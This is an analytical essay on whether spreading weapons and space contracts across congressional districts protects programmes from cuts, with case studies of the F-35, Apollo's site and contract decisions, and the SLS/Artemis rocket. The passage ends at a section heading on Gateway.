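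The four main F-35 contractors also contributed $326,400 to members of an earlier Joint Strike Fighter Caucus in the first year of the 2012 election cycle, according to an analysis by two watchdog groups that DefenceTalk reproduces. The F-35 was originally called the Joint Strike Fighter. Companies tend to give to members who already agree with them, so the donations are weak evidence that money changed anyone's position.

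The union campaign did not stop purchases from falling. The Air Force bought 60 F-35As, its version of the aircraft, in fiscal 2021. The 51 it could buy in fiscal 2024 were the most since then, according to *Congress offers procurement boost for F-35 jets in FY24 spending bill* (Cohen, 2024), so it must have bought 50 or fewer in each of the two years between. The union had more success with its other aim, protecting the planned total of 2,456 aircraft for the three services. That total was still the official plan in 2024, although purchases were planned into the 2040s and legislators did not yet have to fund the later ones.

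Even the programme's critics disagree about how much the jobs matter. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *New Report Raises Doubts about F-35 Jobs Claims*, job claims were a major reason Congress had not examined the programme more seriously. Hartung (2014) argued in *Playing the Defense Jobs Card Isn’t Working Anymore* that there were too few F-35 jobs in too few important places to decide the programme's funding. Hartung's view fits the local numbers better, but members of Congress may have believed the company's figures, in which case exaggerated job claims could still have won votes.

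### What Congress bought, 2024 to 2027

If the suppliers protect the programme, Congress can be expected to resist when the Pentagon asks for fewer aircraft. The F-35A figures give some idea of whether it does. American fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | F-35As requested | F-35As funded |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 48 | 51 |
| 2025 | 42 | 44 |
| 2026 | 24 | 24 |
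| 2027 | 38 | undecided in November 2026 |

From 2024 to 2026 the Air Force requested 114 F-35s and got 119, about 4 per cent more. Congress added three in the first year, for $277 million, and two in the second. In the third year the Air Force cut its request almost in half, as Defense One (2025) reported, and Congress accepted the cut even though the F-35 had suppliers in 48 or 49 states. Congress funded 47 F-35s across all three services for fiscal 2026.

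Congress was divided over how many F-35s to buy even in a year when it added aircraft. The Pentagon requested 68 F-35s of all versions for fiscal 2025. According to *How many F-35s to buy?* (Losey, 2024), the House defence authorization bill reduced the number to 58 and barred the Pentagon from accepting ten of those until it had fixed problems with the aircraft. House appropriators wanted 76, while the Senate Armed Services Committee kept the original 68. New computer hardware was about a year late, and the military had refused delivery of the newest jets since July 2023. The authorizers who wanted fewer aircraft planned to keep the roughly $1 billion saved in the programme and spend it on making the F-35 work properly.

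The fiscal 2027 request rose to 85 aircraft, but Defense News (2026) reported that only 32 were in the regular budget. The other 53 depended on a $350 billion reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority and which would provide money outside the yearly appropriations. By November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

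Senate appropriators then moved part of the purchase into their regular bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists 25 additional aircraft: 15 for aircraft carriers, five that can land vertically and five F-35As. With the 32 in the regular request, that would make 57, ten more than in 2026 and 28 fewer than the Pentagon wanted. The five F-35As would cost $704 million, or about $141 million each. The three that Congress added in 2024 were about $92 million each, though the two sums may not cover the same equipment.

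Suppliers may have helped to win these 25 aircraft, but the committee's wider bill suggests another explanation. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of one-time requests into the regular budget, including money for missiles, drones and missile defence, and argued that such programmes need steady yearly funding. Appropriators also have more control over money that passes through their own bill. They would probably have rescued some F-35s even if Lockheed Martin had built the whole aircraft in Texas.

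The record includes no serious attempt to cancel the programme, which would be a better test. One reason is that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all came to depend on it. In the 1990s several kinds of American fighter were approaching retirement, and the Clinton administration concluded that it could not afford a separate replacement for each service. Congress then ordered the designers to include a version that could land vertically, apparently after heavy lobbying by the Marine Corps. Hubinger (2019), in *Can the F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter Avoid the Fate*, contrasts the F-35 with the F-22, a fighter for the Air Force alone. A legislator who wanted to cancel the F-35 would have to explain what three services should fly instead, wherever the suppliers were.

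### A promise of 850 aircraft

On 22 October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a ten-year framework for at least 850 American F-35s. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*, reports that the framework also covers initial spare parts, upgrades and maintenance, and that Lockheed Martin will spend at least $7 billion of its own money on the programme. The company expects to keep building 156 aircraft a year, including those for foreign buyers.

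The American share averages 85 a year, the same as the 2027 request. At the 2026 rate of 47 a year, the United States would buy 470 in ten years, so the framework would commit it to 380 more. If the framework becomes a binding multiyear contract, it could insure the program against cuts, because a later Congress that wants to return to 47 a year may have to pay a cancellation penalty or accept a higher price for each aircraft. Lockheed Martin's $7 billion would also strengthen its case against a cut, since it could say that it had expanded its factories because the government promised to buy. The two sides have yet to write the contract that would determine whether the government must repay any of that money, and neither has published a total value or a price per aircraft.

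The Pentagon has promised to buy the 850, but only Congress can authorize and fund them. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 in June 2026 for a defence bill that would permit multiyear F-35 contracts, and the House bill had a similar provision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senate Committee Backs Multi-Year Deals for F-35, F-15EX*. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the state with the most F-35 jobs per resident, was one of the two senators who had proposed the idea. Neither bill had become law by late November. The Senate appropriators' summary of their own draft lists extra F-35s, spare parts and upgrades, but no multiyear F-35 contract. Multiyear contracts normally last five years at most, so a ten-year purchase would need two contracts or a special exception.

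The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns the Pentagon against treating multiyear contracts as a "panacea", especially for weapons with immature designs or unproven production. It adds that without enough money in the regular budget, such contracts tie up a growing share of defence spending and leave less for unforeseen needs. The case for a multiyear F-35 contract rests on the aircraft's established production line and the difficulty of negotiating each purchase separately. Breaking Defense reported in September 2025 that talks over the previous contract, for 296 aircraft, had taken about two years.

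A long commitment may also weaken the pressure on Lockheed Martin to fix the aircraft. The Pentagon's testing office raised this objection in 2016, when the company wanted a block purchase of about 450 planes, according to Hartung's article in HuffPost. The objection is still somewhat persuasive, because the current package of upgrades is about five years late.

### Work for the partner countries

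Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon also spread the work abroad, to countries whose legislatures would have to pay for the aircraft. In many arms sales, the buyer insists on offsets, which guarantee its companies a certain amount of work in return for the order. F-35 partners instead paid towards development, which entitled their firms to bid for subcontracts. Lockheed Martin and its main suppliers were supposed to award these on price and quality.

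The rule was meant to keep costs down, but it made the political insurance unreliable, since a government could pay its share and its firms could still lose the bids. Kapstein (2005), in *Capturing Fortress Europe*, reports that the Norwegian parliament threatened to leave the programme in April 2004 because Norwegian firms had won too little work. Britain had paid about 10 per cent of the development cost and expected at least 10 per cent of the work. Italy bargained hard and won an option to assemble its own aircraft, which eventually led to the assembly line at Cameri.

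Ethan Kapstein, a political economist at the business school INSEAD, argues that the partnership was a "Trojan Horse" for getting an American fighter into Europe. In 1994, a Pentagon advisory panel had recommended that the United States design the aircraft with exports in mind but not develop it with other countries, because joint development would make the programme harder to manage and more likely to fail. The Pentagon chose joint development anyway. Its procurement budget was shrinking, and European firms were building three competing fighters, the Eurofighter, Rafale and Gripen. Kapstein reasons that if Dutch or Italian companies had F-35 contracts, they and their workers would press their governments to buy it. He calls this "capture", the economist's term for an industry gaining control over the government decisions that affect it.

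Kapstein's account explains why the Pentagon ignored its advisers, but it fits some countries better than others. Britain needed a vertical-landing aircraft to replace the Harriers on its carriers and was unlikely to pay for one alone. Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands had all helped to build the F-16 and were looking for a successor. Kapstein was also writing in 2005, when the partners could still refuse to buy. All of them eventually agreed to buy F-35s, but by 2024 so had twelve other governments, bringing the total to 19 with the seven partners. Those twelve had no partner's role in development, so the aircraft had attractions besides workshare, although some of them also got work, as Japan did with its assembly line at Nagoya.

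Turkey had 12 F-35 production sites in Hartung's 2014 count, compared with 24 in Britain, 30 in Australia and 36 in Italy. Despite this work, the United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019, after it took delivery of Russian S-400 air defence missiles. American officials feared that the Russian system could gather information about the F-35, but the Turkish government would not give up the missiles, even at the risk of losing the aircraft. Lockheed Martin had to find new suppliers for the Turkish parts, and production continued.

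Since 2025 some allies have also worried that the United States might use the aircraft against their interests. Axios reports that in March 2025 a Danish politician said he regretted his country's purchase and called for a boycott of American weapons where possible. The Pentagon denied that it could disable foreign F-35s remotely with a "kill switch". Danish firms have F-35 contracts, but these did not prevent the purchase from becoming a political issue there. A country that already flies the aircraft has a stronger reason than contracts to stay in the program, because it will need American parts and support for decades.

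Foreign workshare both weakens and strengthens the F-35's political insurance at home. Work that goes to Italy doesn't go to an American district, and Hartung found that 88 of the 138 major contractors he identified were foreign companies working outside the United States. But foreign customers also pay for American jobs. In the 2026 parts contract, other governments provide more than two thirds of the funding that Mexico Business News lists, while most of the work happens in Fort Worth. If allies cancelled their orders, American legislators might have to choose between paying more for each aircraft and accepting slower production.

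### Has dispersal made the aircraft more expensive?

The Pentagon expects to spend at least $485.2 billion on developing and producing 2,470 F-35s. Operating and maintaining the American fleet until 2088 will cost much more. In April 2024 GAO put that cost at $1.58 trillion, 44 per cent above its 2018 estimate. The aircraft has also been unreliable. On average only about half the fleet was ready to fly missions in fiscal 2024, against a target of 65 per cent, according to Defense News.

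Costs had risen early too. GAO's estimate of the cost per aircraft rose from $81 million in 2001 to $161 million by 2014. The increase is consistent with Spinney's front-loading, but also with an honest underestimate of a difficult project, and the totals alone cannot separate the two. Lockheed Martin now gives an average price of $82.5 million for a recent F-35A, but that leaves out most of the development cost.

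Most of what GAO describes has little to do with where the F-35's suppliers are. GAO attributes the increase in lifetime cost partly to the Air Force's decision to fly its F-35s for 11 years longer than planned, which would add just as much to the cost if a single factory built the aircraft. GAO also cites the fleet's failure to meet its reliability and maintenance targets. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, told reporters in April 2026 that earlier budgets had underfunded the F-35 and that the new budget should get more of the jets ready to fly.

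If dispersing the work has harmed the program, the harm is more likely to be in the supply chain. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon blames both development and supply-chain problems for the late upgrades. Much of the delay comes from one new processor, which shows that a single component can hold up an aircraft with well over a thousand suppliers. But Lockheed Martin would probably have bought the processor from a specialist even if it had built nearly everything else in Fort Worth. A long supply chain is also hard to inspect. Hartung reported in 2014 that Northrop Grumman and Honeywell had used Chinese magnets and sensor parts in violation of American law, and Lockheed Martin was still finding Chinese magnets in the aircraft years later. These parts came from China because of price or availability, and buying them created no jobs in any American legislator's district.

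None of these findings is based on a comparison between the F-35 and a similar aircraft built in fewer places, so they don't show how much spreading the work adds to the cost. The Senate Armed Services Committee seems to think the Air Force has too few suppliers for some purposes. Its 2026 bill would require a plan to improve the supply of spare parts for all Air Force aircraft through more competition and a wider supplier base. Spreading production of different parts across more districts would not create that competition.

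High maintenance costs can make the programme look more valuable to Congress. AeroDynamic's $72 billion estimate includes spending on repairs, spare parts and technical support. If the F-35 breaks down more often, this spending rises and so does the programme's estimated benefit to the American economy.

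## Apollo: where the moon programme's money went and why support still fell

Apollo fits poorly with the idea that spreading contracts across districts protects a programme. Firms in nearly every state worked on it, yet NASA's budget began to shrink more than three years before anyone walked on the Moon. NASA later cancelled three landings even though it had already ordered the rockets for them.

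### Four new sites in the Gulf states

In the spring of 1961 NASA had no factory, test stand or launch pad big enough for a moon rocket. Between June and October it chose four new sites, all in states on the Gulf of Mexico. *Chariots for Apollo*, an official NASA history, gives mostly practical reasons. The rocket would have to travel by barge, so NASA wanted waterways that did not freeze, and it already had centres in Florida and Alabama.

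A study compared eight possible launch sites, including Hawaii and Christmas Island, and found only two that were cheap, flexible and safe enough: White Sands in New Mexico, and Merritt Island, beside the existing launch pads at Cape Canaveral in Florida. NASA chose Merritt Island. It then considered government plants left over from the war for the rocket factory. It rejected one near St Louis because the Mississippi often froze there, and took another at Michoud, near New Orleans. Engineers at the Marshall centre in Huntsville, Alabama, were developing the rocket but could not test its largest stage there, because the noise and vibration might have damaged buildings. NASA therefore bought 54 square kilometres of forest in Mississippi and acquired rights over another 518 nearby, and almost 100 families had to move.

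NASA might well have made these three choices even if legislators had taken no interest, but that is much harder to argue for the fourth, a centre near Houston to develop the spacecraft and control the flights.

### How NASA came to choose Houston

The engineers who needed this centre were working at Langley in Virginia. *Suddenly, Tomorrow Came* (Dethloff, 1993), NASA's official history of the Houston centre, describes a meeting about where to move them. Abe Silverstein, who ran spaceflight programmes at headquarters, wondered aloud where Albert Thomas's district was. Thomas, a Texas Democrat, chaired the House appropriations subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. A colleague told Silverstein it included Houston, and they looked at an atlas.

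Thomas had been asking for a NASA laboratory since 1958. When NASA decided to build one in Maryland instead, he told its administrator that the agency would not get a cent of the $14 million for it unless it moved to Houston, according to *The Houston Manned Spacecraft Center* (Blair, 2020). NASA built the laboratory in Maryland anyway, but its managers now knew what Thomas wanted.

On 16 May 1961, nine days before Kennedy proposed the moon landing, NASA officials John Parsons and Philip Miller flew to Houston. George Brown, who co-owned the construction company Brown & Root and chaired the board of Rice University, met them at the airport. He was a friend of Thomas and one of the biggest donors to Lyndon Johnson, the Texan vice president who chaired the government's Space Council. Brown told the visitors that Rice would be willing to let the government have land that Humble Oil had given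 the university. In June, Thomas presented a plan for the land to NASA's new administrator, James Webb.

NASA settled its formal criteria only in August. *Chariots for Apollo* summarizes them from a memo that Webb sent Kennedy on 14 September. The site had to have:

- access for barges, a commercial airport and a military airfield nearby
- good telephone links, electricity and water
- local industry and construction workers
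- a university and an attractive community close by
- about 1,000 acres of land, with room to expand
- a mild climate that allowed outdoor work for most of the year

Parsons led the survey team, which included Miller and visited 23 sites in Florida, Louisiana, Texas, California and Missouri. Supporters of Boston, Rhode Island and Norfolk in Virginia took their case directly to NASA's leaders. The governor of Massachusetts lobbied so hard that Kennedy asked Webb about it. Senator Stuart Symington spoke up for Missouri, and George Miller, acting chairman of the House space committee, did the same for California.

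The team ranked MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa first, largely because the Air Force planned to stop flying bombers from it. Rice's land in Houston came second, and the Benicia Ordnance Depot near San Francisco third. Then the Air Force decided to keep MacDill open, and Houston moved up to first. Webb and his deputy, Hugh Dryden, chose Houston, and NASA announced the decision on 19 September.

Tampa came first under NASA's criteria, so the agency had not written them to guarantee a win for Houston. Still, the weather requirement counted heavily against Boston, and barge access turned out to matter less than NASA had expected. Contractors built the spacecraft in California and New York and sent them to Florida for launch, so the finished craft did not need Houston's waterways.

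### Did Johnson overrule Webb?

In a popular version of the story, Johnson made the decision. According to PBS's *Mission Control, Houston*, Webb chose Mare Island in California and Johnson overruled him. In the same account, Johnson ruled out Florida by declaring that mission control had to be at least 125 miles from the launch site, then raised the minimum to 250 miles when Florida's supporters proposed Tampa.

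PBS cites no document for this, and several details conflict with the records. Mare Island was not among the 23 sites the team visited. The criteria in Webb's memo include no minimum distance from the launch site. PBS also says Rice leased the land to NASA for 99 years, but according to *Space Task Group Gets a New Home and Name*, a chapter of another NASA history, the government received 1,020 acres as a gift and bought 600 more for $1.4 million.

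Other accounts give the main role to someone else. The Houston television station KHOU mentions reports that Thomas traded favours with Kennedy. Rice University's *Houston, we have a space program* (2009) gives much of the credit to Brown. It also says that Kennedy himself wanted the centre in Massachusetts, his home state, which would mean he let Webb decide against his preference.

In *Interview I*, Webb (1969) said that Johnson "never meddled" and never spoke to him about who should get a contract. This is limited evidence, because it does not cover the choice of a site and Webb gave the interview to Johnson's own presidential library three months after Johnson left office. Webb also said that Kennedy kept the important decisions about space for himself, which makes it less likely that a vice president could simply overrule NASA's administrator.

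According to the documents, Thomas played a larger part than Johnson. NASA officials considered Houston because of Thomas's influence over their budget, before they had any criteria for choosing a site. Webb sent word to Johnson, Thomas and Brown on 23 May that Houston was under consideration, so Johnson knew early. No document cited in these histories shows Johnson reversing a decision, though he could have done so by telephone without leaving a record.

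The evidence of interference is stronger for the contract to design the centre. The Army Corps of Engineers managed construction and drew up a list of 20 suitable firms. According to Dethloff, its staff shortened the list three times without including Brown & Root, and Corps headquarters had the company put back each time. A group of firms led by Brown & Root then won the $1.5 million contract.

Thomas's interest in Houston was ordinary pork-barrel politics. Choosing Houston could also give NASA political insurance, but that insurance depended on pleasing one powerful chairman rather than on spreading work across hundreds of districts.

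### California's share

NASA decided where to put its centres, but contractors largely decided where to do their work. From fiscal 1962, more than 90 per cent of NASA's spending went to outside contractors. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) lists $22.7 billion of prime contracts by state. The figures cover all of NASA's work, of which Apollo was never more than 60 per cent.

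| State | Share in 1961 | Share in 1965 | Share in 1968 | Total, 1961–68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 39.1% | 45.7% | 37.7% | $9.9bn (43.7%) |
| New York | 11.5% | 8.4% | 12.7% | $2.3bn (10.0%) |
| Louisiana | under 0.1% | 8.7% | 6.6% | $1.7bn (7.5%) |
| Alabama | 9.8% | 5.8% | 5.6% | $1.4bn (6.0%) |
| Florida | 1.3% | 4.4% | 9.6% | $1.3bn (5.7%) |
| Texas | 3.2% | 3.6% | 6.7% | $1.1bn (4.7%) |
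| Missouri | 11.2% | 4.2% | 0.3% | $0.8bn (3.7%) |

The top six states received more than three quarters of the money. After the 1960 census, they elected 130 of the 435 House members and 12 of the 100 senators. Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin together elected 88 House members but received only about 4 per cent of the money between 1964 and 1968. North Dakota received $321,000 in eight years.

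California had an advantage before the moon programme began because the aerospace companies were already there. In fiscal 1963, four of NASA's five largest contractors did most of their NASA work in the state. One of them, North American Aviation, received 23 per cent of the money NASA awarded to business that year. By June 1968, NASA had committed $4.1 billion to two of the company's contracts, for Apollo's command and service module and the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. Grumman's lunar module, built on Long Island, accounted for another $1.6 billion.

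NASA's top three officials approved the winning firm for every major contract. They could consider more than price, since NASA awarded about 90 per cent of its contract money by negotiation rather than by lowest bid. They presumably knew that choosing North American Aviation meant sending the work to California. But few firms could build a spacecraft, and some of the best were in states that already had plenty of NASA money.

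Louisiana's share depended on NASA's choice of site. The state's NASA prime contracts rose from $79,000 in fiscal 1961 to $355 million in 1965, after Boeing and Chrysler moved into the government's plant at Michoud. Something similar happened in Houston, where awards reached $644 million by 1968, according to NASA's history of its centre there. About three quarters of that money went to local divisions that five national companies, including General Electric and IBM, had opened to be near the new centre.

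Missouri lost nearly all its NASA work. McDonnell Aircraft in St Louis built the capsules for NASA's first two crewed programmes, Mercury and Gemini, and the state's NASA contracts reached $272 million in fiscal 1964. They were worth $11 million four years later, after both programmes had ended. Missouri had an influential senator in Symington, and Webb had once been a director of McDonnell, but neither connection prevented the decline.

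These figures cover only the main contracts. They exclude the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, so California's actual share was even larger. They also exclude NASA money spent through other agencies, such as the Corps of Engineers, which may be why Mississippi, with its enormous test site, shows only $15 million. Subcontracts spread some of the work to other states, and PBS reports that Apollo had contractors in nearly all 50. A map of suppliers would therefore have looked far more even than a map of the money.

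### Webb's search for allies

Webb understood how Congress handled money. He had run the federal budget office under President Truman and then worked in business with Robert Kerr, an Oklahoma oilman and senator who chaired the Senate's space committee in 1961. According to Dethloff, Webb believed that relying on private contractors would build a stronger constituency for NASA's programmes.

Webb thought about regions in much the same way. PBS reports that he asked Robert Gilruth, who led the spacecraft engineers and did not want to leave Virginia, what the state's senator Harry Byrd had ever done for him. Webb made the point more politely in a June 1961 letter to Gilruth. He wrote that he seriously doubted NASA would be allowed to put several thousand more people in Virginia, and he mentioned the land in Houston that Thomas had told him about.

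NASA's spending at universities was small, but it gave the agency another set of local supporters, including university presidents who could speak up for it in towns with no aerospace industry. In his memo to Kennedy, Webb placed the new centre "in close association with Rice University" and other institutions in the region, and Rice received $192,000 for graduate fellowships. From 1962 NASA also paid for doctoral fellowships and laboratories at universities across the country. In Texas, nearly all of NASA's money in Austin went to the University of Texas, and all of it in College Station went to Texas A&M.

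A new centre could go to only one place, so the choice also disappointed the areas that missed out. Newspapers in Newport News, near Langley, complained for months about what Virginia had lost to Houston. Areas that NASA had turned down alleged political influence, which NASA flatly denied. Critics also accused NASA of serving special interests when it bought extra land beside the site Rice had donated.

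*James E. Webb and the Grand Strategy of the Moon Landing* credits Webb's political skill with getting Apollo to the Moon on time but concludes that he failed to secure the programme's future.

### The budget peaked in 1965

Fiscal years then began in July, so fiscal 1965 ran from July 1964 to June 1965. The award figures in the table come from Van Nimmen and colleagues' book, which stops at 1968. They include payments to other agencies and universities.

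| Fiscal year | Appropriation to NASA | NASA's awards |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $1.0bn | $0.8bn |
| 1962 | $1.8bn | $1.6bn |
| 1963 | $3.7bn | $3.2bn |
| 1964 | $5.1bn | $4.6bn |
| 1965 | $5.3bn | $5.2bn |
| 1966 | $5.2bn | $5.0bn |
| 1967 | $5.0bn | $4.7bn |
| 1968 | $4.6bn | $4.1bn |
| 1969 | $4.0bn | – |
| 1970 | $3.7bn | – |
| 1971 | $3.3bn | – |
| 1972 | $3.3bn | – |
| 1973 | $3.4bn | – |

Between 1965 and 1971 NASA's appropriation fell by 37 per cent, or by about half after inflation. Most of the fall had already happened by the time Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, at the start of fiscal 1970.

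NASA had planned landings up to Apollo 20, but in January 1970 it cancelled that mission so that the mission's rocket could launch Skylab, a space station. In September it cancelled two more to save money, and Apollo 17 made the last landing in December 1972. A photograph in Dethloff's book shows leftover Apollo and Saturn hardware travelling by barge to the Houston centre for display.

NASA had already paid for most of the hardware for the cancelled landings, so flying them would have cost relatively little. By the reasoning of the ten-district example, in which money already spent made a programme cheaper to finish, they should have been easy to defend. But the suppliers had been paid too. A firm that has delivered its last rocket stage has no production jobs to lose if the rocket never flies, so its representative in Congress has less reason to object. Spreading the work across districts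 may protect a programme during production but do very little for it afterwards.

### What raised the budget and what brought it down

The new sites cannot explain why Congress approved Apollo, because NASA chose them after Kennedy's speech. Rivalry with the Soviet Union is a better explanation. The Soviets had put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first man in April 1961. Before Kennedy's election, a House committee had already called for a Moon expedition within the decade, while President Eisenhower had refused to "hock my jewels" for one. Overton Brooks, the Louisiana Democrat who chaired the House space committee, urged Johnson on 4 May 1961 to back a strong civilian programme. Brooks (1961) stressed national prestige, and his state had almost no NASA contracts at the time.

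Kennedy cared more about the race than about exploration. He said "I'm not that interested in space" at a taped meeting where he and Webb disagreed about Apollo's priority, according to NASA's analysis. By 1963 people were discussing cutting the budget or relaxing the deadline, and Kennedy was suggesting a joint mission with the Soviets, the historian John Logsdon said in a talk reported by Seattle Astronomy (2015).

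Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 probably helped protect the goal, since abandoning it would have looked like abandoning him. His successor, Johnson, had supported the moon programme from the beginning. The highest appropriation came in the following fiscal year, so Kennedy's death is a poor explanation for the fall and may even have delayed it.

The Vietnam War put much more pressure on the budget. Johnson asked for $5.1 billion for NASA for fiscal 1968, and Congress cut about half a billion even though the agency had contractors in nearly every state. Johnson was also seeking a tax increase to help pay for the war, and in 1968 Congress made spending cuts a condition of passing it. A fire that killed three astronauts during a test in January 1967 had also weakened NASA politically.

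Part of the fall would have happened even in peacetime. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, wrote in the foreword to the data book that costs were lower in 1967 and 1968 because Apollo was moving from buying hardware to flying it. The state figures fit this explanation. Between fiscal 1966 and 1968, prime contracts fell by 27 per cent in California and 38 per cent in Alabama, where firms had been developing and building rockets and spacecraft. They rose by 72 per cent in Florida, which launched them, and by 38 per cent in Texas, which controlled the flights. Texas gained even though Thomas had died in February 1966.

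That shift explains why Apollo needed less money, but Congress could have spent the savings on new space projects, as Webb had hoped. It had less reason to do so once the United States was clearly ahead of the Soviets. The first landing, in July 1969, won the race, and later landings had less political value.

Spreading the work across states may have helped in a more modest way. Congress never cancelled the moon landing, and cuts fell more heavily on what was planned to follow it. The centres in Texas, Florida, Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana outlived Apollo and later worked on the Shuttle and Artemis. Their local jobs gave legislators a reason to keep them open, though NASA would still have needed somewhere to launch and control its flights.

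### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had no elected legislature that could refuse to fund a moon programme, so its engineers competed for the support of a few leaders. According to Logsdon, the Soviets did not decide to try for a landing until 1964. Sergei Korolev's design bureau got the job of landing on the Moon, and a rival bureau under Vladimir Chelomei got the job of flying around it. Chelomei had hired the son of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but he lost his patron when Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. Korolev's bureau later took over much of the work on the flight around the Moon.

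Korolev died in 1966, and his N1 rocket failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet leadership stopped work on it in 1974. The main N1 factory was in Kuibyshev, but its workers had no representative who could lose an election over the decision.

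## From the Shuttle to Artemis: a rocket with suppliers in every state

After Apollo, NASA's sites on the Gulf of Mexico switched to work on the Space Shuttle. Workers at Michoud built the Shuttle's fuel tanks, engineers in Mississippi test-fired its engines, and NASA launched it from Florida and controlled its flights from Houston. Its boosters came from Utah. By 2010 NASA was about to retire the Shuttle, and President Obama wanted to cancel Constellation, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The towns around these sites faced a loss like the one St Louis suffered when Gemini ended.

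Congress responded with the NASA Authorization Act of 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Artemis* (2026) explains that the act ordered NASA to develop a crew capsule, now called Orion, and a heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), that NASA could make more powerful in stages. The act also required NASA to extend or modify existing contracts where practicable, and to use its existing workforce and suppliers.

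NASA had good engineering reasons to reuse engines that had flown for 30 years, and it might have chosen them anyway. But the law left it little freedom to start again with new firms in new places. The F-35's contractor chose its suppliers and then told legislators about the jobs, whereas with SLS, legislators ordered a rocket that would keep many existing jobs.

Artemis now has suppliers in all 50 states, according to *Boeing's moon rocket faces uncertain future under Trump's NASA* (Pashankar, 2026). This count has the same weakness as Lockheed Martin's count of states for the F-35, but Pashankar credits the supplier network with helping the programme survive repeated attempts to cancel it.

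### The plan to stop after three flights

By 2025 SLS was an obvious target for budget cutters because it was years late and each flight cost about $4 billion, four times the initial estimate. In May 2025 the White House proposed ending SLS and Orion after three flights, after which NASA would buy rides from commercial companies. The first flight, in November 2022, had carried no crew. The second would take astronauts around the Moon, and the third would land a crew there.

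Boeing, which makes the rocket's core stage, and Lockheed Martin, which makes Orion, sent lobbyists to Congress. Pashankar reports that they concentrated on two Texas Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Brian Babin. Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and Babin the House Science Committee, which write NASA's authorization bills. Babin's district includes the Johnson Space Center, which Albert Thomas had worked hard to get for Houston.

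By July, Cruz had used a reconciliation law to win about $6.7 billion for SLS, Orion and Gateway, a planned space station in orbit around the Moon. NASA can spend the money until 2032. According to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *House Committee Approves New NASA Authorization Bill* (2026), Cruz also added language to continue SLS and Orion for at least two flights after the third. The law protected a national programme, but it also included plain pork-barrel spending, since another of Cruz's provisions required NASA to send Houston a spacecraft that had carried astronauts.

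The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026) notes that $2.6 billion of the $6.7 billion was for Gateway. The remaining $4.1 billion would cover roughly one of the two additional flights, at $4 billion each, so SLS still needed money from Congress every year.

The episode is good evidence that local interests helped the rocket. Republicans were supporting most of President Trump's other priorities that summer, but two of them had strong local reasons to oppose him on this one. The episode is weaker evidence that spreading the work over 50 states helped. The lobbyists went to two committee chairmen from one state, much as NASA's managers had once worried about Thomas. Mike French, a space policy consultant, told Pashankar that the result reflected the programme's strength with "some key members of Congress". A rocket with suppliers in only ten states, including Texas, might have had the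 same defenders.

The same White House budget would also have cut nearly everything at NASA except human spaceflight. In January 2026 Congress rejected those cuts too and passed a $24.4 billion budget that nearly matched existing spending, according to Aviation Week's *Senate Passes $24.4B NASA Spending Bill* (2026). Members did not vote to keep science missions going for the sake of the rocket's suppliers, and some of their support for SLS may also have come from a general liking for NASA.

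### NASA drops the upgrades

A rocket's upper stage fires after the lower part has fallen away, and on Artemis missions it pushes Orion towards the Moon. The first three SLS rockets use a stage adapted from the Delta 4, a rocket no longer in production. NASA had no more of these stages, so from the fourth flight it planned to use a larger one, the Exploration Upper Stage, which Boeing had been developing since 2017. The larger stage would make the rocket taller, which also required a new mobile launcher, the platform and tower that carry the rocket to the pad.

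On 27 February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that the agency would build neither. NASA had just taken the second SLS off its launch pad to repair faults that resembled those on the first rocket more than three years earlier. Isaacman blamed the long gap between launches. He wanted to launch about every ten months and, The Space Review reports, argued that changing the design would make each rocket "a work of art" and slow launches further.

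He also changed the missions. Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise docking with landers from Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin. Its Moon landing moved to Artemis IV in 2028.

Congress did not resist, which suggests that suppliers did not protect every part of the programme. The Senate Commerce Committee had largely written the 2010 law that called for the upgrades. Yet on 4 March it unanimously approved a new authorization bill that left them out, although an earlier draft had included them. SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026) reports that the bill called for a NASA briefing on making SLS simpler and cheaper, with a standard design. Cruz was one of the bill's two lead sponsors. The bill also called for "an alternative technology" to replace the upper stage, according to Starlust's *Breaking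 down the NASA Authorization Act of 2026* (2026). Two days after the vote, NASA named the Centaur V as the replacement, a stage that United Launch Alliance already made for its Vulcan rocket.

The House had taken a slightly different approach. Its Science Committee had voted 37 to 0 on 4 February, before Isaacman's announcement, for a bill that reaffirmed support for SLS and Orion. An amendment by Babin also let NASA buy commercial flights for crews and cargo going to the Moon and Mars. The two chambers would have to agree on one text before either bill could become law, but NASA ordered contractors to stop work on the upgrades in February and March without waiting for that.

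Boeing did not fight the decision publicly. Steve Parker, who ran its defence and space business, said that its workforce and suppliers were ready for "the increased production needs". Boeing was losing the upper stage but keeping the core stage, and launching every ten months instead of every three years would require many more core stages. Lockheed Martin could likewise expect to supply more Orion capsules. Isaacman said that he had discussed the plan with important members of Congress and had heard no objections. In his public statement, Babin raised questions about safety and complexity rather than jobs.

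### Gateway loses its place

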